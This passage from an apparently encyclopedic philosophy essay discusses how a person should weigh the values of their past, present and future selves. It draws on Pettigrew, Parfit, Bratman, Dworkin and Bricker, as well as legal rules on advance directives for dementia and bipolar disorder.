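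This solution has trouble with Blandine's case. She presumably practised so hard because she wanted to be a musician. If so, her earlier selves were investing in their own project, and their wishes get no weight under the principle. Pettigrew suggests that they may have been trying to put her in a strong position to choose when the time came. But selves who wanted her to be free to choose have little reason to complain if she chooses physics. The principle therefore does least for the people it seemed designed to help, those who gave up a great deal for one particular ambition. Pettigrew's more modest claim, that it is *permissible* for Blandine to give weight to her old wishes, survives this objection.

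### Tying oneself to the mast

Someone who foresees that their wishes will change can try to control what their later self does. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and live, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any orders to release him. His case is unusually easy because the enchanted Ulysses is a worse judge of where to steer, the enchantment will soon end, and afterwards he will be glad he was tied up.

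The economist Thomas Schelling discussed cases in which it is harder to side with the earlier self. *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984) describes women who ask their obstetricians to withhold anaesthesia during delivery. Some don't even want a mask of nitrous oxide within reach, because they know they would use it. A woman who asks for the gas during labour isn't under a spell, and she knows more about the pain than she did when she made her plan, so she has the evidential authority on that subject. Schelling thought of people in such conflicts as having rival selves who take turns in command, and recognised that it can be hard to know which one to help.

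Behavioural economists have often described a person as a far-sighted "planner" and a short-sighted "doer", and treated the planner's preferences as the ones that matter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked what justifies this (reported in Mitrouchev and Buonomo, 2023, *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*). The doer may be having one of the best experiences of their life, even if they would have decided against it in advance and will regret it afterwards.

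Calling the planner the true self doesn't answer Sunstein's question, because it assumes that the planner has the authority in dispute. Mitrouchev and Buonomo consider some simple rules for settling the matter and find them all arbitrary. The person's first preference could win, or their present one, or the one held by most of their selves. Under the last rule, if a life contains a hundred selves and fifty-one of them prefer one option, that option wins. But Mitrouchev and Buonomo suspect that economists would reject this result if the fifty-one were doers, which would mean that the economists weren't relying on majority rule.

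Pettigrew offers a defense of the planner in some cases. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has always valued facing death without the comfort of religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. On Pettigrew's account, Bill still values integrity above comfort, but terror is interfering with the way his values normally guide his actions. That is why temptation feels like a struggle. If Bill had acquired new values, he would call the priest without inner conflict. So Bill shouldn't call the priest, because doing so would go against his present values.

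Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who sees Michelangelo's *Pietà* at the Vatican, is deeply moved, and converts. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident and also asks for a priest. It is permissible for her to call one because her values really have changed.

The account works well for Bill if he is torn. But onlookers can easily judge a late conversion by their own beliefs, so that a fellow atheist sees panic where a religious person sees sincerity. Inner conflict isn't a perfect test either, since people who are really changing their values often feel torn for a while. Without independent evidence of what Bill values now, the claim that his atheism is still his true view has the same fault as the claim that the planner is the true self.

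### Sticking to a resolution

Most people who try to control their later selves simply make up their minds and hope to stick to it. The philosopher Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), calls an intention a resolution if the person forms it partly to withstand desires they expect to have later. He thinks temptation often works by changing people's judgment. Someone who has resolved to give up smoking may come to think, when a friend offers a cigarette, that one won't hurt. In Holton's view, it is usually rational to keep the resolution by not reopening the question, because people reason badly when tempted.

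Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, agrees that refusing to reconsider is often sensible, but points out that people sometimes reconsider. He imagines someone who resolves in the morning to drink only one glass at a party that night. She knows that at the party she will think it better to drink more, and that she would regret doing so the next day. If she sticks to one glass, she acts against her judgment at the time, which doesn't look like governing herself. But if she drinks more, she abandons her plan, which doesn't look like governing herself over time.

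She could avoid the problem by betting that she will keep to one glass, since that would give her a new reason to do so. She could also reason at the party that her judgment differs from what she thought in the morning and what she will think tomorrow. Bratman doubts that this would persuade her. At the party she believes that those other judgments are mistaken, and the argument would apply equally if she had never made a resolution. It is also not enough to say that the resolution represents what she really thinks, because her present judgment would normally have a better claim to represent it.

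Bratman's solution is that she may also care, for its own sake, about governing her own life over time. If this matters enough to her, it gives her a reason at the party to keep to her plan, and she can come to judge that it would be better to stop at one glass. The same concern helps with choices in which neither option is better. Bratman uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If he decides to stay and then switches, both decisions reflect things he values, but he has less control over the course of his life than if he had stuck with one.

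This explains how willpower can be a form of self-government. Bratman thinks Ulysses's ropes are not, because although Ulysses successfully manages his later self, he isn't governing himself while the Sirens sing. But the explanation gives the earlier self only limited authority, since the drinker's reason to keep her resolution comes from something she still cares about at the party. Bratman accepts that her other concerns can outweigh that reason, in which case she may drop her plan. If she didn't care about keeping the resolution, it would give her no reason to act on it.

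Some philosophers worry that keeping a resolution makes the later self a tool of the earlier one. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, discuss someone who decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch, and at noon buys one without thinking about it again. David Velleman argues that the morning's decision must give the person a new reason to buy the burrito, since otherwise their earlier self would just be controlling them. Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that a new reason doesn't remove this threat, because a robber who says "your money or your life" also gives people a new reason to do what he wants. They add that Velleman's account gets the person's motives wrong, because the person goes to lunch to have a delicious burrito, not to protect their ability to make plans.

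They think there was never a problem to solve, because the person at noon is the same agent as the person at breakfast and is acting on their own freely formed intention. That seems right about lunch, but it doesn't help with Fernando's pension, because once he has retired he will no longer have the intention he had when he signed.

### Dementia and the wishes of a former life

With dementia, the later self may be unable to understand what the earlier self wanted. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches and spent time with a book, though she turned its pages at random. Dworkin asked readers to suppose that years earlier, while fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she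 then caught pneumonia, should her doctors treat it?

Dworkin answers by distinguishing two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests concern what makes a life genuinely good, such as achievement, close relationships and living up to one's ideals. People think they can be mistaken about these, and would be worse off if they failed to recognise them. Margo has an experiential interest in going on living. But Dworkin thinks she also has critical interests, and that her earlier convictions determine what they are, because she no longer has any view of her life as a whole. Franklin-Hall explains that, for Dworkin, value "cannot be poured into a life from the outside", so the person who lives the life has to supply it. If Margo thought that ending her days in this state would spoil the life she had made, treating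 her would go against her critical interests. Dworkin thinks it would also violate her autonomy, though he allows that there might be other reasons for not carrying out some requests of this kind.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejects this because she thinks a patient's interests depend on their present mental and physical capacities. Dignity and privacy may matter a great deal to most competent people, but she considers it nonsense to say they affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients. Dresser has also argued that people who sign advance directives may know very little about what their life with dementia will be like. Margo may have expected misery and confusion. If so, her directive rests partly on a false prediction, and her contentment gives her doctors a reason to doubt the directive. Some critics add that the patient may no longer be the person who signed.

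The argument from ignorance is strongest if Margo feared suffering. It has little force if she correctly predicted that she would be content and was horrified by that prospect. She would then be objecting to living that way at all, however pleasant, so reports that she is cheerful would not answer her objection.

Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that past convictions can matter, but thinks Dworkin turns to them too soon. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things. They can say what makes something worthwhile, and they feel pride or shame about whether they live up to their values. They can do this without a view of their whole life. As long as they can value things, she thinks others should treat them like anyone else whose values have changed. She later lowered the threshold to the ability to care about something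 in a lasting way.

Franklin-Hall tests these views on less dramatic cases. Mr Amato is reasonably content in his care home but often walks around half-dressed. He used to think privacy was essential to a dignified life. Ms Bell takes great pleasure in giving the family heirlooms to her neighbours, although keeping them in the family once meant a lot to her. When her daughter reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject.

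On Jaworska's later view, Ms Bell's old wish about the heirlooms has no weight at eighty-five, because she still cares about making other people happy. If by eighty-eight she had lost the ability to care about anything, the wish would count again. Franklin-Hall finds this very odd. Ms Bell's daughter, if she could see the change coming, would have to think that keeping the heirlooms wasn't good for her mother now but would be in three years. He also asks why whether an old value still counts should depend on whether the person cares about unrelated things. Ms Henderson, for example, always gave a share of her income to her church, but because of dementia she no longer understands why. Whether she still has an interest in giving shouldn't depend on whether she cares about something else.

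Franklin-Hall instead asks whether the person has really revised the value. If they can still understand what they used to value and why, they are answerable for having given it up, and their present view counts. Someone who has lost that understanding hasn't changed their mind, so the old value remains their last authentic judgment and stays relevant to their interests alongside whatever they value now. This would explain why Parfit's poems and Mr Amato's privacy seem so different. Parfit could still think about poetry and had given it up, while Mr Amato may no longer understand what privacy meant to him.

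The test is hard to apply, though. Ms Bell's joke might mean that she no longer understands, or it might be a polite way of telling her daughter to stop worrying about the silver. Franklin-Hall also doesn't claim that a surviving old value should always prevail. He writes about what is good for the patient, and sets aside questions about the right to decide and about matters of life and death. His view gives Margo's doctors a reason to take her directive seriously, but it doesn't settle whether they should follow it.

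### Advance requests in law

Dutch courts decided a case much like Margo's, except that the patient had asked to die. In 2016 a doctor in a nursing home ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. The woman had left a written request for euthanasia, but its wording also suggested that she expected to choose the moment herself, which she could no longer do. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and relatives held her when she moved during the procedure. Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder, and a court in The Hague acquitted the doctor in 2019.

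On 21 April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court let the acquittal stand. It ruled that a doctor may act on an earlier written request when advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express their will. The request must cover that situation, and the doctor must meet the other legal requirements, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Doctors may interpret an unclear request using other evidence about what the patient wanted. They must also consider whether the patient's present behaviour suggests that the request no longer fits the circumstances.

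The ruling gives the earlier self less power than Dworkin's argument would. A doctor may act on a directive but doesn't have to. And because the patient must be suffering unbearably, a written request wouldn't be enough for someone as contented as Margo.

Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical aid in dying since 30 October 2024. The person must have a serious and incurable illness that will leave them unable to consent, and must sign the request while they still can. With a professional's help, they describe the symptoms that should later trigger it. Professionals can act on the request only once the patient shows those symptoms and appears to be suffering unbearably. They must respect any refusal the patient expresses, so the later self has a veto even when they may not understand what they are refusing. When the scheme began, Canada's federal Criminal Code still didn't allow such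 advance requests, and Quebec had told its prosecutors not to charge professionals who followed the provincial rules.

Refusing treatment in advance is much less controversial. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a valid advance refusal binds doctors. If it covers life-sustaining treatment, the person must have put it in writing and signed it before a witness. It stops being valid if the person has done something clearly inconsistent with it. Without a binding refusal, whoever decides for the patient must consider both past and present wishes, but the Act sets no fixed weights. Margo's document would therefore carry far more legal force in England as a refusal of antibiotics than as a request to die.

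### Directives for episodes of mental illness

People with bipolar disorder sometimes want to bind themselves as Ulysses did. A self-binding directive tells doctors to treat the person during a future severe episode even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008. Unlike Margo, the people who write them have usually been through an episode before and expect to recover. Because they can look back on what happened, they have better evidence about both states than most people who try to bind their later selves, and they can rewrite the directive after they recover.

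*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel and colleagues, 2021) reports on an online survey sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK in late 2017. Of the 932 people with a self-reported diagnosis of bipolar disorder who completed it, 565 answered the open question about self-binding directives. Of these, 463 (82%) were in favour, 65 (12%) were against and 37 (7%) were ambivalent.

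Of the 463 supporters, 411 (89%) gave as a reason that their thinking and behaviour become distorted when they are unwell. This is a claim about evidential authority, and it comes from people who have experienced both states. It also answers some of the suspicion about true selves, because these supporters aren't relying on an economist's assumption that the planner knows best. Ambivalent respondents mostly worried about practical matters, such as how to write a directive and whether anyone would carry it out properly. Opponents had practical worries too, but some said that their thinking when unwell was valid, or that the directives might violate their human rights.

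The respondents volunteered and were mostly white British, so the percentages may not hold for everyone with the condition. People in a severe episode were presumably less likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence of what people want when planning for an episode than during one. The opponents who defended their thinking when unwell show that even people who have experienced both states can disagree about which one to trust.

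## Choosing by present values or by a weighting of all one's selves

Someone who can't decide which of their selves to trust still has to act, and the simplest policy is to act on the values they hold when they choose. This is the present-aim theory. Parfit preferred a critical version, on which some desires are irrational in themselves and others may be rationally required. On the plain version, Fernando should sign away a tenth of his pension today because he now wants the charities to have it. If he no longer wants that in retirement and can still cancel, he should cancel then.

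The main rival to choosing by present values is the self-interest theory, on which people have most reason to do whatever would be best for them over their whole lives. This theory gives the later self a claim on present choices, because what happens to a person at seventy matters as much as what happens to them now. Parfit argued that the theory is unstable because it puts a person's own interests ahead of other people's but gives equal weight to every time in that person's life.

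### Proximus and the timing of pain

In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit imagines a man called Proximus, who cares less about pains simply because they are further in the future. He knows the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret his attitude. He often puts off a mild pain even though he knows he will suffer a much worse one later. Self-interest theorists have to call this irrational, and they seem to have an excellent argument, that a later pain hurts just as much.

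But a pain also hurts no less when it is someone else's, and the self-interest theory allows people to prefer a severe pain for a stranger to a mild one for themselves. So its defenders can't use this argument against Proximus without undermining their own view. They may answer that a later pain will still be Proximus's own, unlike a stranger's. Parfit agrees, but thinks this shows only that time and personal identity are different, not that identity matters and timing doesn't.

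They could also say that timing obviously makes no difference, but Parfit doubts that people believe this. He imagines a patient who wakes up in hospital not knowing whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, which a drug has made him forget, or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the ten hours. If that hope isn't irrational, timing matters at least between past and future, and it is harder to criticise Proximus for caring whether things are near or far. Pointing out that nobody can change the past doesn't help, because prisoners who are certain to be tortured this afternoon can't change that either, yet they will be greatly relieved when it is over.

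In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit turned this into a general objection to the self-interest theory. An impartial morality is neutral between people and between times, while the present-aim theory makes reasons depend on both the person and the moment. The self-interest theory makes them depend only on the person, so its defenders have to justify a halfway position to critics on both sides. This doesn't establish the present-aim theory, since someone persuaded by the objection could adopt an impartial morality instead. The examples also involve pain, which Proximus will dislike whenever it arrives. Fernando and his retired self disagree about what is worth having, and neutrality about the timing of pain doesn't settle that.

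### Prudence and the persimmon

Nagel defended neutrality about time in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that reasons are timeless, so a person who will have a reason to do something later has a reason now to prepare for it. Someone who will need to speak Italian next month should start learning it, even if they have no wish to today. Nagel thought that a person who ignored such reasons would be treating their future as less real than their present.

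Nagel also gave a counterexample to Humeanism, the view, named after David Hume, that reasons come only from present desires. A person has a passing desire today to eat a persimmon tomorrow, but won't want one when tomorrow comes. On the Humean view, they seem to have a reason to buy one. Maslen (2002), in *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon*, reports that Nagel considers this a clear case of irrationality. Humeans can't avoid the problem by excluding all present desires about the future, because they need those desires to explain why people save for old age. Maslen argues that Humeanism, correctly understood, can account for both prudence and acting on other present desires about the future.

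A Humean can reply by asking whether the desire is conditional on its own persistence, as Erik's wish for the theme park was. Most people who want a persimmon tomorrow want it only if they will still feel like eating it, so buying one they won't feel like eating doesn't fulfil their desire. If the desire isn't conditional, acting on it looks less strange. A man might want to eat a persimmon tomorrow, the anniversary of his grandmother's death, because she grew them, and he might buy one knowing he won't be hungry.

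Humeans have more trouble with people who don't care about their future at all. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, describes a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock without a rope. If he falls, he may spend the rest of his life disabled and cursing his younger self, but he says he doesn't care. If only present desires give reasons, he seems to have no reason to be careful. Parfit thought future agony always gives people a reason to avoid it now, and counted this against theories that base reasons on desires.

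The philosopher David Sobel tries to keep reasons tied to desire by adding a principle that future reasons transfer to the present. If the mountaineer will have a reason to want healthy legs, he has a reason now to protect them. Sobel defends the principle by arguing that a person is the same individual throughout their life and serves their own concerns by following it. Shemmer replies that this assumes what Sobel has to prove, that future concerns count now. A man's birthday in ten years will be his own, but that's no reason to celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines a man with intellectual interests who will later care only about getting rich. Under Sobel's principle, he should already be working towards his future fortune, although he sees nothing attractive in that life.

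Shemmer himself thinks that future reasons sometimes count in the present. People often misjudge what they currently care about, so they have reason to keep their attitudes to the future fairly stable and not to trust every passing feeling of indifference. The mountaineer may care about his legs more than he thinks. This argument probably gives most reckless young men a reason for caution, but it gives none to one who really doesn't care.

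People react differently to the man who will break his legs and the man who will love money because few people at any age think it is good to be in pain. The future businessman's enthusiasm for money depends on values he hasn't yet acquired. Someone can therefore accept Nagel's point about pain without agreeing that their later ideals have any authority over them today.

### When acting on present values backfires

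Acting on present values at every moment can leave a person worse off by the values they hold most of the time. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives the example of someone working at one o'clock who would most like to spend five minutes on social media. Their second choice is not to log on, and their last choice is half an hour there. But they know that after five minutes they will want to stay for the full half-hour. If they act on their preferences at each moment, they will log on and stay, and at 1:31 they will agree with their one o'clock self that this was the worst outcome.

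They can do better by predicting their own behaviour. If they know they would stay, they can decide not to log on, which gets them their second choice. If an app could cut them off after five minutes, they could install it beforehand and get their first choice minus the cost of the app. Both strategies fit the present-aim theory because they serve what the person wants at one o'clock.

In the example, the one o'clock preferences are easy to favour because they return as soon as the person logs off. But a new parent's preferences may last for the rest of their life. A parent who binds themselves to their former priorities can't expect their later self to return to those priorities and be grateful. This makes it more attractive to look for a standard that doesn't favour any one moment.

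### Averaging over a life

Bricker looks for such a standard in the case of the old man who despises the goals he achieved in his youth. He thinks neither the young man's verdict nor the old man's is acceptable on its own. The man would have lived more prudently if he had satisfied both standards, perhaps by growing into an old man who could accept his youthful goals, and less prudently if he had satisfied neither.

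Bricker averages the values a person gives to their life at each time while they are living it. He rejects adding these values up because a longer life would then score more just for being longer. For example, a man with incurable cancer can die at fifty or live one more year in severe deterioration. At every point in either life, he gives 101 to the shorter life and 100 to the longer one. Adding up a value for each year gives 50 × 101 = 5,050 for the shorter life and 51 × 100 = 5,100 for the longer one, although he always prefers the shorter one. The averages are 101 and 100, which match his preference.

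A choice may also change the preferences that go into the average. Bricker imagines a pill that would make a man a miserable slave but also make him prefer whatever actually happens to any alternative, so he would rank his miserable life above every other. Bricker therefore scores each possible life by the preferences the person would have in that life and compares the scores, rather than asking whether the person would prefer the life they got.

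Bricker applies this to a philosopher who hates the countryside and can either take a teaching job in Wyoming or drive a taxi in New York. If he moves, he will come to love rodeos and be more satisfied with his life than he would be as a taxi driver. Bricker thinks Wyoming is the prudent choice, even though the taxi driver would be appalled by it. Decades later, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist also asked what prudence recommends when an action will shape the preferences used to judge it. His example, a choice between Oxford and fiddling in Sweden, has the same structure as Bricker's. If we use the earlier numbers for that case and leave aside the years before the choice, Bricker's method gives 0 for Oxford and 8 for Sweden. The philosopher would never regret staying at Oxford, but that doesn't raise its score.

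The method also seems to favour taking a pill that would make someone completely satisfied with whatever happened to them. Bricker doubts that the contented person would still be the one who took the pill, and says that a sharp enough break in a person's preferences is like death. His defence therefore depends on a view about personal identity. He also leaves open whether it is rational to be prudent in his sense. A present-aim theorist could accept all his calculations and still ask why anyone should act on the average.

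### Pettigrew's Aggregate Utility Solution

Pettigrew thinks people should choose by an average of all their selves' values, though not necessarily one that counts each year equally. He first considers whether something that stays fixed could settle the disagreement between those selves. Someone who prefers roller coasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along. But nothing similar seems to stay constant when a person becomes a parent. People can also ask which values they would like to have. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values only seriousness but wishes he cared a little more about frivolity. However, opinions about which values to have can change along with the values.

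Pettigrew instead applies to every choice the idea he used for Blandine, that a person is a group of selves. The self who is choosing makes decisions for the group until, as Pettigrew puts it in a short summary of the book, it steps down and the next one takes over. It should choose the option with the highest value on this formula:

V(a) = Σ_z Cr(z | a) × [Σ_t w(t) × u_t(a, z)]

- *a* is an option, such as joining the police, and V(a) is its overall value.
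- *z* is a possible outcome. Its description must include how the person's values develop.
- Cr(z | a) is how likely the choosing self thinks *z* is, supposing that they choose *a*.
- *t* is a time in the person's life, and w(t) is the weight of the self at that time. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1.
- u_t(a, z) is how much the self at time *t* values choosing *a* and getting *z*.
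- Σ means "add up", over all the outcomes (Σ_z) or over all the times (Σ_t).

The formula uses the values of every self but the beliefs of only the choosing self. Pettigrew's reason is that a person's beliefs at different times are all meant to get the facts right, so the choosing self can already treat its other selves' beliefs as evidence.

Aneri's choice between the police and conservation illustrates this. The numbers below are invented, on the assumption that joining the police would change her values but conservation work would not.

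| | Value to Aneri now | Value to the later self who has that job |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 10 | 10 |
| Police | 4 | 11 |

Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves, gives her later self a weight of w and gives her present self the rest. Conservation scores 10 whatever w is. The police job scores 4 × (1 − w) + 11 × w, which is 4 + 7w. This exceeds 10 only if w is more than 6/7, or about 86%. With equal weights, the police job scores 7.5 and she should choose conservation. If she expects ten years with her present values and forty with a police officer's, and counts every year equally, her later self's weight is 0.8 and the police job scores 9.6, which is still less than conservation.

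She may also be unsure whether her values would adapt. If she gives this a 70% chance, and thinks the police job will otherwise stay at 4, its score is 0.7 × (4 + 7w) + 0.3 × 4 = 4 + 4.9w. This is at most 8.9, so she should choose conservation even if her later self gets all the weight.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. Pettigrew gives conservation a 5 both now and later, and the police job a 3 now and a 10 later, so police work wins once the later self's weight exceeds 2/7. But he also says that police work would suit Aneri's later self only *very slightly* better than conservation suits her now. The gap between 11 and 10 fits that description better than the gap between 10 and 5, and it makes the case for joining the police much weaker.

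### Putting two selves on one scale

The calculation assumes that an 11 from Aneri's police self means more satisfaction than a 10 from her present self, and it isn't obvious what could make that true. Pettigrew measures how strongly a person values something by the risks they would take for it. Their worst outcome gets 0 and their best gets 100. A third outcome gets 60 if they are indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. But other pairs of numbers would work as well as 0 and 100, just as they would for the fixed points of a thermometer.

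So the police self's attitude to risk can't show that 11 is more accurate than 22. If the figure is 22, police work scores higher once the later self's weight passes 1/3, rather than 6/7. Adding a constant to all the police self's numbers would also change the result, because that self exists only if Aneri joins the police, and so the constant would raise the score of only that option. To combine her selves' numbers, she needs both a common unit and a common zero. R. A. Briggs raised this problem for different selves of one person in 2015, and Pettigrew works through several possible solutions.

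The economist John Harsanyi thought that people could compare others' satisfaction by imagining themselves in each person's position. To use this method, Aneri would have to accurately imagine being the person she would become as a police officer, and this is hardest for the choices that would change her most.

She could also assume that the best outcome is equally good for every self and the worst equally bad. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise his score for lemon ice cream just by thinking up worse tortures, which would lower the bottom of the scale.

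A more promising idea is to look for something whose value hasn't changed, such as chocolate ice cream, which Aneri presumably likes as much in the police as she did before. However, the formula assigns values to complete outcomes, and eating chocolate ice cream as a police officer is worth more to her police self than to her present self because her police self values the job more. Only the difference in value between eating chocolate and eating vanilla in the same job stays the same, which gives her a common unit but leaves her without a common zero.

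Pettigrew's own solution compares a change in value over time with a difference in value at one time. Suppose Aneri now gives 4 to being a police officer who eats chocolate ice cream and 3 to being one who eats vanilla, a difference of 1. If she can tell that joining the police would raise the value she gives the chocolate outcome by the same amount, her police self must give it 5. A second comparison of this kind fixes the rest of the scale. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make these judgments. That seems reasonable for someone looking back after experiencing both sets of values, but Aneri has to make them before she joins.

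### Why take an average

Pettigrew's argument for averaging starts from the idea that a group's view should be no further from its members' views than necessary. In his example, three people rate a trip to the cinema and a game of darts. Omar gives them 3 and 6, Pepijn 8 and 9, and Quentin 6 and 3. The group's ratings can't be 6 and 1, because 6 and 4 are closer to each person's own ratings.

If cinema ratings run along one axis of a graph and darts ratings along the other, the three people's ratings are the corners of a triangle. The points on or inside it are exactly the weighted averages of those ratings. For any point outside the triangle, some other point is closer to all three corners, whereas moving a point inside it towards one corner always moves it away from another. The same holds for any number of people and options, provided that distance between sets of ratings works like ordinary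 distance in space. Pettigrew defends this assumption about distance with five conditions on how to measure disagreement, one of which is that adding a topic on which two people agree doesn't move them further apart.

The argument supports averaging without favouring any particular weights. The corners of the triangle are weighted averages in which one person has all the weight. A present-aim theorist can therefore accept the whole argument and give the choosing self a weight of 1. To rule that out, Pettigrew needs a separate reason for giving other selves some weight.

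### Unstable results

Averaging can also give opposite recommendations depending on how much detail a person includes. Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which might be a biography of the president or a drama set in the city. Maura values the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and she is 75% confident that it's the biography. Her expected value for going is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% confident that it's the drama, so her expected value is also 1. Both value staying at home at 0, so both want to go. But if they average their values for each film, both films get −1 and they should stay in.

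Pettigrew shows that the same thing can happen within one life. A man is considering adopting Sophie, a girl who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. At every stage of his life he would give adopting her an overall value of 2 and not adopting her a value of 1. But some of his later selves would reach that 2 by valuing one temperament at 6 and the other at −10, then weighting each by how likely they then think it is. If he gives his selves equal weight and averages their overall values, he should adopt. If he describes the outcomes in more detail, including Sophie's temperament and how his own opinions develop, adoption scores 0 and he shouldn't adopt.

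Pettigrew answers that we should keep adding detail until nothing further would change the value that any past, present or possible future self gives to an outcome. This settles which calculation is correct, and it fits Maura and Noni well, since their agreement depended on incompatible guesses about the film. In practice, though, nobody can list everything their possible future selves might care about, so someone could leave out one important detail, get the wrong answer and have no way of noticing.

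### What the weights should be

Pettigrew thinks rationality requires almost nothing of the weights except that they add up to 1. He denies that people must weight all their selves equally, because that could alienate them from their own decisions. With equal weights, Aneri might have to act on values that seem foreign to her now if she had many years as a police officer ahead of her. He suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one, and some to past selves who made sacrifices. He also thinks something like a moral duty requires people to give their future selves some weight, because present decisions affect those selves. This duty is his reason for not giving all the weight to the choosing self, but it doesn't determine how much the other selves should get.

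In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Susanne Burri (2022) thinks this leaves the theory with little practical use, and she returns to the example of Fernando and his pension. In the published version of the book, Fernando expects to want the money in retirement for portraits of himself and his pets, and Pettigrew concludes that he should sign it over to charity now. But the formula supports that conclusion only if Fernando gives his present self enough weight, which rationality doesn't require him to do.

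Pettigrew can say that Fernando can reasonably favour his present self because he is more closely connected to it. Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, who wants portraits now but knows she will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she would commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to hold that Fernanda's later values are morally better and so deserve more weight. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this view too, because he never claims to have listed every relevant consideration. Burri sees this flexibility as the problem, though she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

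The formula does rule out some choices. If Aneri valued police work less than conservation now, and her police self would also value it less than her conservation self would value conservation, no fixed division of weight between present and later selves could justify joining the police. When her present and later selves disagree, the formula gives only the weight the later self would need to override her present preference. For Aneri that weight is 6/7, which someone who thinks her present values should decide will say is too much.

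### Autonomy for a changing person

Autonomy means directing one's own life, and many philosophers think it requires people to endorse their preferences on reflection. Pettigrew asks when they have to endorse them. If endorsing a preference while having it is enough, an addict who is content with the addiction may count as autonomous, which some philosophers deny. If people must have endorsed their preferences beforehand, many parents won't count as autonomous, because before having children they would have rejected the priorities they now have.

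It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to the self at each time. Many theorists think people lose autonomy when someone removes an option they would have chosen. If each self has its own claim to autonomy, Fernando reduces his retired self's autonomy by signing. If only the whole person counts, he may not reduce anyone's autonomy. A weighted average of values doesn't settle this, because the retired self could get a generous weight in the decision and still object to having no say in retirement.

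Changing values are also a problem for a popular test of when governments may steer people's choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges, such as putting an option at the top of a list, if the people nudged are better off by their own judgment. Pettigrew, drawing on work by L. A. Paul and Sunstein, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child he doesn't want. He comes to love the child, and when he finds out what the government did, he says he is glad, because otherwise he would have missed the most important thing in his life.

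His later approval is sincere and he now knows all the facts, but the government still seems to have violated his autonomy, because it got his approval by changing the values he would judge it by. Pettigrew doesn't offer a better test. Requiring the earlier self to approve of the methods in advance would rule out this campaign, but it might also rule out a gentle reminder to someone who is slightly against getting a flu jab and would be glad of it by the end of winter.

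## Whether the later self is the same person

Someone who sees Fernando as one man who will change his mind may find no reason to follow Pettigrew in treating him as a group of selves. Pettigrew draws on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, in which the ties between a man at forty and the same man at seventy can be strong or weak, and their strength can matter morally.

### Memory, intention and character

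In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit compares the survival of a person to the survival of a nation. It may be unclear whether the English nation survived the Norman Conquest, but once historians know what happened to its people and its political system, there is nothing left to discover. Parfit thinks the same is true of people. On the Complex View, as he calls it, a person's identity over time just consists in physical and psychological continuity. On the Simple View, identity is a further fact beyond these continuities, and it must hold completely or not at all.

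Parfit sets the body aside as morally unimportant and concentrates on direct psychological links. A memory links a person to the experience remembered, an intention links them to the later act, and a lasting character trait links its different expressions. Psychological connectedness means that such links hold between two times, and it comes in degrees. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of these links. In Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century example, a brave officer remembers being flogged as a boy. Years later, as a general, he remembers his exploits as an officer but has forgotten the flogging. The general has continuity of memory with the boy, but no direct connection of memory.

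Because connectedness can become weak, Parfit thinks it can be natural to describe a life as successive selves, much as historians divide English history into Anglo-Saxon and medieval periods. He suggests that some moral claims weaken along with the connections. A convict who is only weakly connected to the man who committed the crime may deserve less punishment, as an accomplice deserves less if he played a smaller part. A person's old promises may also bind them less.

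Parfit doesn't think his account entails any of this. Some people believe that children inherit their parents' commitments, and they could say that later selves inherit the commitments of earlier selves in the same way.

### The Russian nobleman

Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent to revoke the document.

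Normally, a person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit allows an exception when something clouds the judgment of the person who received it. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can ignore his begging. But the nobleman is of sound mind. Parfit concludes that his wife can think herself still bound only if she thinks she made the promise, in some sense, to someone else. That person would be the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her.

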